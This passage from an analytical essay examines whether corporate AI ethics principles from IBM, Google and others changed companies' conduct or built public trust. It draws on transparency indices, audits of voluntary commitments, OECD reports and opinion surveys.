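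One good reply to the charge is that principles can turn into something firmer. The EU expert group took much of its 2018 draft from AI4People, and the requirements in its final guidelines appear in the preamble of the AI Act. The IEEE's question about how to make systems transparent led to a standard with testable levels of transparency. On this view, it is a mistake to judge a principle by whether it binds anyone in its first year. This is a fair defence of documents meant to lead to rules, but a weaker defence of a company's own list, which the company can rewrite before any legislature acts on it.

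The other reply is that a published commitment gives staff and critics something to hold a company to. For example, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The commitment did not make Google publish on time, but without it the lawmakers could have complained only that Google was being secretive.

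For this to work, the promise has to be specific enough that others can tell when it is broken. Lawmakers could check whether Google had published a model card, but not whether it had offered "appropriate" explanations. The promise also has to stay in place, and Google's removal of its weapons exclusion in 2025 shows how quickly a company can withdraw one.

The accusation and the replies can both be true of the same list of principles. A company may publish a list mainly for its reputation and later find that employees take it seriously. The more useful question is whether companies and developers act differently once a list exists.

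### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a general code for computing professionals that is separate from the ACM's 2017 statement on algorithms. A control group got no such instruction. The researchers found no effect on participants' decisions.

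This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that reading a list of principles will make developers behave better. It is also stronger evidence than Hagendorff's claim that guidelines mostly do not affect decisions, since Hagendorff describes that part of the analysis as theoretical.

The experiment leaves some room for doubt. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by choosing well, and many of them may have known the right answer without the code. With 168 participants, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. It also tested only the effect of being told to consider a code. IBM's focal points can refer a project to its ethics board, which can attach conditions to it, so a developer there may follow a principle that didn't influence her when she read it. This fits Mittelstadt's argument quite well, since doctors don't follow medical ethics merely because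 they have read the four principles.

### How much IBM and Google disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company by the points it earns on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond.

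Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, the highest in the index's history, and gave Google 41 for Gemini 2.5, almost exactly the average. IBM earned every available point for the resources behind its Granite 3.3 model, while Google got none for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outside researchers to reproduce it, and the only one to let outsiders such as auditors see it.

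IBM therefore did more than it had promised in 2018, which was to disclose only the "major sources" of its training data. Demand from IBM's customers is a simpler explanation for this than the principle. Businesses that build on a model want to know what is in it, partly because they may be held responsible for it. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points on resources as the others. Two of them, Writer and AI21 Labs, took second and third place.

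The index itself may have had some influence. Wan and colleagues report that after the first edition, companies developed internal procedures for the index and published information they had kept private. IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, seven years after it wrote the principle but only one year after the company first appeared in the index. But most companies' scores fell in 2025, and the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, so being measured seems to encourage companies that expect to do well.

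Google's score fell by six points from 2024, but this is weak evidence that it became more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made several others stricter.

The index also covers only some of the commitments in the seven sets of principles. It gives points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that disclosed low pay for its data workers could earn the same point as one that disclosed good pay. No indicator specifically covers unfair bias or whether people can get an explanation of decisions about them. IBM's score of 95 reflects how much it disclosed about making a model, which would not help a refused loan applicant find out why the bank turned her down.

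### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Sixteen companies, including Google and IBM, signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

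On average the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%.

The table sets these results beside the transparency index for the five companies that founded the Partnership on AI.

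| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 39 |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 |
| IBM | 53.3% | 95 |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | 66.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Declined to take part |

All five accepted the same eight tenets in 2016, including one on open research and dialogue, so the tenets don't explain why their records on the transparency index differed nine years later. One had the best score in the index's history, another scored well below average and a third declined to take part.

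IBM has the best transparency score in the table and the lowest score on the White House commitments. Its low score is partly because the commitments suit some companies better than others. IBM scored zero for protecting its model weights, but it has less to protect after release because anyone can download the weights of its main models. A poor fit can also raise a company's score. Eight of the 14 companies with full scores for marking AI-generated sound and pictures did not make models that produce either.

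Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work a company had kept private, so some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than inaction. But the commitment to protect children was so vague that they credited any reasonable step towards it. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

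The assessment barely covers bias. The title of one commitment mentions avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination", but the text below it refers to safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, so the assessment used those as its indicators.

The bigger difficulty is that a company can satisfy a commitment without changing anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would surely have done anyway to sell them. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, work that brings in no money. These results are what one would expect if companies mostly kept the promises that already suited them, though two results can't establish a pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, to show what they did and whether it was new.

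An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which they summarise, had similar results. The magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done in a year, and six replied. It found progress on safety research and on technical measures such as watermarks, but much less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

### What the OECD's reports show in 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, now runs a system for the kind of report that Wang and colleagues wanted. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire for organisations to report how they apply it. The OECD launched the first version in February 2025, and Brookings counted 39 questions in it.

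The OECD published 25 reports that year. It then simplified the questionnaire, added questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and opened it to more organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The new version received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. That is not many for a scheme backed by the G7. At the launch, the OECD (2026) asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but it now says it will use those submitted by 15 January 2027.

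The new form is better for comparing organisations, because several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. A reader can count how many organisations say they do something and then see what each means by it, which the counts of principles could not show.

The first detailed results, published on 1 December in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, concern AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 said they build or use agents. Of these, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 described how they deal with agents over a system's lifetime. Only eight described assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

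The difference between 20 and eight matters in practice. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its loan records and email. The underlying model may pass every test when tested alone, but the agent may still send one applicant's bank statements to another. If the bank assessed only the model, it would miss this risk, yet it could truthfully report that it had a practice for identifying risks.

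Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since one very small company told the OECD that it checks what each AI tool "could do without human action". The figures are self-reported, and every organisation volunteered to answer. Organisations that did not volunteer probably do less, so the share across the whole industry may well be lower than eight in 26.

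## Whether the principles have built public trust

IBM wrote in its 2018 principles, "For the public to trust AI, it must be transparent." Read literally, this means only that people will not trust AI without transparency. They may still distrust transparent AI.

*Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, by Francesca Rossi of IBM, lists principles from all seven organisations and calls them "an important first step". Rossi argued that without good answers about bias, explanations and responsibility, "many will not trust AI" and so will not make full use of it. Rossi also argued that companies that produce AI have to earn trust by being open about their data policies and design choices. The figures in the article support these claims only loosely. In a study by IBM's own institute, 60% of companies feared liability and 63% said they lacked the skills to use AI, but neither figure measures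 public distrust.

### From a published list to public trust

Published principles can raise public trust only if people hear of them, believe the organisation means them, see it follow them, and trust it or its AI more as a result. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 adults hear of a company's principles, 50 of those believe the company means them, and 10 of those see evidence that it follows them. Even if all 10 come to trust the company, public trust rises by only one percentage point. A survey of 1,000 people would probably not detect that change, because its margin of error is about three points.

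Few people seem to have heard of the principles. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the EU had published its AI Act months before the survey began in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). A company's principles get much less news coverage than a law, so even fewer people have probably heard of them.

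Those who do hear of the principles may not believe them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that net trust (trust minus distrust) was positive only for respondents themselves, their families and their friends, and was −14 for AI companies. This makes the claim that principles build trust partly circular, because people must already trust a company a little before its promise can make them trust it more.

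A promise may also address something other than people's main worries. Of the 13 risks in the Melbourne study, bias worried the fewest people (68%), and hacking and other security risks worried the most (85%). Losing contact with other people worried 83%, but none of the four questions used in this comparison covers it. Bias may deserve more worry than it gets, but a bank that announces tests for bias will do little to reassure customers whose main fear is losing contact with human staff.

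### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

A direct test of the claim would be fairly cheap. Researchers would randomly assign a few thousand adults to read either a company's AI principles or a text of the same length about the company's history. Participants would then say how much they trust the company to use AI responsibly and, separately, how far they would rely on one of its systems. Because assignment would be random, any difference between the groups larger than sampling error would be due to the principles.

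Adding more groups would make the experiment much more informative. One group could read the principles with an auditor's report that the company had kept them, and another could read them with news that the company had dropped a principle. The researchers could also observe behavior, for example by having participants choose whether to send their bank statements to the company's loan software or to a human adviser. Repeating the questions three months later would show whether the effect lasted.

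The experiment would skip the first step, because everyone in the main group would have to read the principles. To find out whether a real announcement changes opinion, researchers would need to survey people before and after it and ask about a second company for comparison. Suppose confidence in Google had risen from 33% to 38% in the year after June 2018, while confidence in Apple had risen from 33% to 37% without a similar announcement. The principles could then account for at most one point of Google's five-point rise.

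A search up to December 2026 found no such experiment or before-and-after survey on any of the seven sets of principles, or on corporate AI ethics statements in general. Such studies may still exist, and the principles may have had an effect.

Existing reviews mostly address related questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes studies of which ethical principles people think developers should put first, and of how far people trust the institutions in charge of AI. Someone can rank fairness first without trusting a company more for having promised it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) matched papers that mention trust to the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, but left open whether a system has to follow all of the principles, or only some, before people trust it. The answer may differ between people, since a loan applicant may care mostly about fairness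 and a hospital patient about privacy.

### What people thought of Google and the Partnership on AI

The nearest thing to direct evidence is an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018 and reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). In one part of the survey, respondents rated their confidence in particular organisations to manage AI "in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five organisations, so each organisation received about 700 to 830 ratings. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) published the detailed results.

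| Organisation | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI | 39% | 19% |
| Microsoft | 38% | 15% |
| Amazon | 35% | 15% |
| Google | 33% | 14% |
| Apple | 33% | 14% |
| US federal government | 27% | 13% |
| Facebook | 21% | 13% |

Google published its AI principles on 7 June, the second day of the survey, so the result does not cleanly measure opinion before publication. It is also a poor measure of opinion afterwards, because few respondents can have heard of the principles within a week. Those who had heard of them had probably also heard of the protests over Project Maven, which might have pushed their opinion the other way. The researchers did not ask about IBM, the Future of Life Institute, AI4People, the World Economic Forum or the IEEE.

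The Partnership did best of the organisations in the table, but many respondents probably knew nothing about it beyond the questionnaire's description, "an association of tech companies, academics, and civil society groups". If so, the 39% is evidence that Americans like the idea of such a body, but it is weak evidence of trust in the tenets, which the questionnaire did not mention.

Facebook had accepted the same tenets as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but confidence in it was at least 12 percentage points lower than in any of them. The survey took place soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. But Zhang and Dafoe had already found Facebook well behind the others in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal became major news. Accepting the tenets did not give Facebook the reputation of its partners, though we cannot tell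 from the survey whether its rating would have been even lower without them.

AI researchers are much more likely than the public to have heard of these documents. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a companion survey of people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions in September and October 2019. They rated their trust in organisations to shape AI in the public interest from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). The Partnership on AI averaged 1.89, just below "a fair amount", between the United Nations (1.74) and the European Union (1.98). Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, and Facebook was again the least trusted American company.

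The principles may have helped, since the researchers knew the field and trusted the Partnership and Google moderately. But no earlier survey exists for comparison, and researchers also base their opinions of Google on other things, such as its published research and what friends who work there tell them. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI policy.

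### Why a trend in trust proves little

Most newer surveys are about companies in general. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how much confidence they have in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Gallup and Bentley University ask, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reported results from a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults, and its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) updated them. Fudzilla's *AI firms lose trust* (2024) reported figures from the public relations firm Edelman that cover a longer period.

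| What the survey measured | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup: Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" on AI | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center: Americans with little or no confidence in companies on AI | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Gillespie and colleagues: people in 17 countries willing to rely on AI systems | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
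| Edelman, in Fudzilla: trust in AI companies worldwide | 61% (about 2019) | 53% (2024) |
| Edelman, in Fudzilla: trust in AI companies in the United States | 50% (about 2019) | 35% (2024) |

Gallup's figures rose up to 2025, while Edelman's fell over the five years after most of the seven sets appeared. Neither change shows how the principles affected public trust, because too much else happened in those years. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI into ordinary life, people began to worry about their jobs, and governments proposed laws. Everyone lived through all of this at once, so there is no comparison group to show what opinion would have been without the principles.

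Google removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and three months later Gallup recorded the highest trust in its series. It is implausible that Americans trusted businesses more because Google had stopped ruling out weapons, so the timing alone does not show what affected trust.

The measured level of trust also depends heavily on whether a survey counts people who answer "some". In Pew's February 2026 survey, 8% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in companies, and another 25% had "some". The combined 33% is fairly close to Gallup's 27%, which also includes people who answered "some".

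More recent figures from Edelman show a further decline. Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that worldwide trust in technology companies had fallen three percentage points from the year before. China was among the few countries where it rose.

Comparisons between countries also don't support the claim that the principles have built public trust. In the Melbourne study, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced ones, and Nigeria was highest at 79%. Yet the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compared came mostly from rich countries, and none came from an African one. People in emerging economies also reported more benefits from AI, which is a much more likely reason for their higher trust than having fewer guidelines.

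### What people say would persuade them

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 83% of people overall agreed that assurances such as the following would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
| --- | --- |
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| A person can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
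| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party has assured it | 74% |

The list overlaps a good deal with the seven sets of principles, but it describes safeguards that are actually in place and does not include a company's promise to provide them. Companies might overlook this difference and read the list as support for publishing more principles.

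The answers are also hypothetical, and agreeing is easy. Few people would say that clear accountability makes them less willing to trust something. In the 17 countries the researchers had surveyed before, the share who said such assurances would help rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while willingness to rely on AI fell. Declining trust in AI may have made people want safeguards more.

The low score for independent assurance is odd, because an outside check is the most obvious thing missing from the principles of IBM and Google. The phrase "independent third party" may have sounded vague. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells assurance services and so has an interest in results like these, although the university's researchers conducted the study independently.

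A statistical model in the same study appears to support the claim more strongly, but it does not show that better safeguards would raise trust. The best predictor of trust in AI was a combination of believing that current safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the organisations that use AI. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about its risks. However, everyone answered all the questions in one survey, so the influence could run the other way. People who already trust AI may assume that somebody has made it safe. Confidence in the organisations is also a kind of trust, so the predictor partly measures the same thing as the outcome.

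### Labels, explanations and disclosure

Experiments avoid some of these problems, and researchers have run them on several things that the principles promise.

Certification labels have had the most encouraging results. In a 2023 study, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease concerns about privacy more readily than concerns about a system's performance. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues likewise concluded in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) that labels increase the adoption of AI by increasing trust.

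These results support a scheme like the IEEE's CertifAIEd more than a list of principles. A label appears when people are deciding whether to use a product, and it indicates that somebody has checked the product. A page of principles on a company's website usually does neither. The experiments can't show whether people's trust was deserved, because participants reacted to the label and not to the assessment behind it. A further experiment could test an attractive label with no assessment behind it. If that raised trust as much as a real one, labels would help companies sell products without helping customers judge them.

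Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies in a 2025 meta-analysis and found a positive but moderate correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. A very strong correlation would have been worrying, because some explanations should reduce trust. If a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan because of her postcode, she ought to trust the bank's software less. Explanations help people most when they raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, and an average over many systems can hide both effects.

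Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Researchers at Washington State University found a similar effect with products. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The university's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that mentioning AI tended to lower emotional trust, which made people less willing to buy.

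IBM's 2018 principles promise to make clear "when and for what purposes" it is applying AI. If these results carry over, keeping that promise could reduce trust in IBM somewhat. They may not carry over completely, because a student who admits to using AI on an essay has perhaps taken a shortcut, while a client who buys IBM's AI knows what it is paying for. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, and a customer who finds out later that a company concealed its use of AI may react much worse. Still, a company that wanted only short-term trust would sometimes do better to say nothing, so wanting to be trusted is not always a reason to be transparent.

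A promise about data may be more likely to build trust. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that people trusted a brand less when they gave personal information to an AI than when they gave it to a human. Participants assumed the AI would share the information with a larger audience and felt exploited. A believable limit on who sees the data might therefore help. IBM's promise to use clients' data only for agreed purposes is such a limit, but it covers only clients.

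### Trust in a system, trust in a company, and use

Trust in AI and trust in the companies that develop and use it are easy to confuse because surveys sometimes find nearly the same figure for both. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, and Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. But one person may trust a bank's software to calculate a credit score accurately and distrust what the bank will do with the score. Another may think a hospital is honest but its new diagnostic system is unreliable. A good safety test should reassure the second person much more than the first.

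In the Melbourne study, people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society. Principles mostly address those last three concerns, so they at least focus on where people have more doubts. But people who find AI useful may start using it without having those doubts resolved.

Use of AI is not a good measure of public trust in it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the earlier question was slightly different. Confidence in companies did not improve over the same period. Seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but about a quarter used a chatbot every day. Some of them may trust chatbots with recipes but not with medical records, and others may use AI because their employer expects it. Software may also assess a person's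 loan application without that person ever choosing to rely on it.

In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe tested whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI, a question related to AI4People's fear of a public backlash. Earlier studies had linked acceptance of genetically modified food and nanotechnology to trust in the institutions that develop and regulate them. But Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans who trusted companies or the government more were no more likely to support developing AI. They had not planned this analysis in advance and called it exploratory. The Melbourne study later found that trust in AI systems did predict acceptance of them. Both findings can be right, because Zhang and Dafoe measured trust in institutions rather than in the technology. If Zhang and Dafoe are right, companies could gain more public trust without increasing support for AI.

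### O'Neill's argument for well-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that increasing trust is the wrong aim. In her view, people should trust only those who deserve it. To do that, they need evidence they can use to judge whether a particular person or organisation is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

Average levels of trust don't show whether people trust the organizations that deserve it. Suppose ten banks use AI to decide on loans, and five of them deserve trust. If people in one country trust only those five and people in another trust only the other five, a survey would find 50% trust in both countries, even though trust is well placed in the first and entirely misplaced in the second.

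There is already some evidence of misplaced trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that about two in three employees relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In the same survey, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI systems. Some people are therefore probably wary of AI in general but careless when they use it. A campaign that made them less wary might not make them more careful, and could make them more careless.

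O'Neill also doubts that transparency is enough. Openness removes secrecy, but deception damages trust most, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people. A bank could put hundreds of pages about its loan software online without helping an applicant judge it. The applicant would benefit from something short that an outsider can check, such as approval rates for similar applicants in different parts of the city.

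On this view, IBM's sentence makes more sense if "trust" means trust that people have good reason for. Transparency may rightly reduce trust in a badly made system. IBM's high score for disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is useful evidence for a client deciding whether to rely on IBM's account of its training data, even if the score doesn't affect national polls.

The argument is limited because most people don't have time to examine every system that affects them. Someone who urgently needs a loan may struggle to find time for even a short audit report. People will usually have to rely on auditors, regulators or journalists, and decide whether to trust them. That decision is easier when the auditor has no reason to please the company.

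### When companies break or withdraw promises

There is little evidence on how a broken promise affects trust in a company's AI. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, states that ethics washing "hurts trust", and that people who think a company is pretending to follow ethical guidelines "may build less trust" in it. This is plausible, but the second claim is tentative, and the effect depends on people noticing the pretence.

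The search for direct evidence found no survey that asked about Google's principles before and after the company removed its exclusions in February 2025. Pew's figure on companies in general was 59% both six months before the change and a year after it. Google's chatbot, Gemini, does not seem to have suffered badly. A year after the change, 24% of American adults used it, more than used any other chatbot except ChatGPT. These figures do not rule out an effect, because confidence in Google could have fallen while confidence in other companies rose, and people may use Gemini mainly because it comes with products they already have.

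Because most people have never heard of the principles, adopting them does not build much public trust, and companies lose little trust when they drop them. The exceptions are people who paid attention, such as the employees who resigned from Google over its military work. Losing their trust can harm a company more than a small movement in a poll would.

O'Neill would care most about whether people can tell that their reasons for trust have changed. Someone who trusted Google in 2024 because it ruled out weapons had lost that reason by the following spring. Google at least announced that it was revising its principles. IBM did not explain the change on its new page, so readers may not notice what it dropped. Both companies could help by keeping the old versions next to the new ones, with dates and an explanation of each change.

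Withdrawn promises should also make people more cautious about the ones that remain. Google kept its exclusion of weapons for less than seven years, so it would be reasonable to give its current principles less weight than a contract or a law. Such doubt is unfair to companies that would have kept their word, but the public cannot easily tell which companies those are.

*Trust in AI* describes a stronger view, that the public will trust AI only when some authority makes organisations take their ethical responsibilities seriously and checks how they interpret them. A company could not drop such duties by editing a web page. But people would have to trust the authority, and in Pew's 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. That was up from 62% in 2024 and higher than the 59% who doubted the companies.
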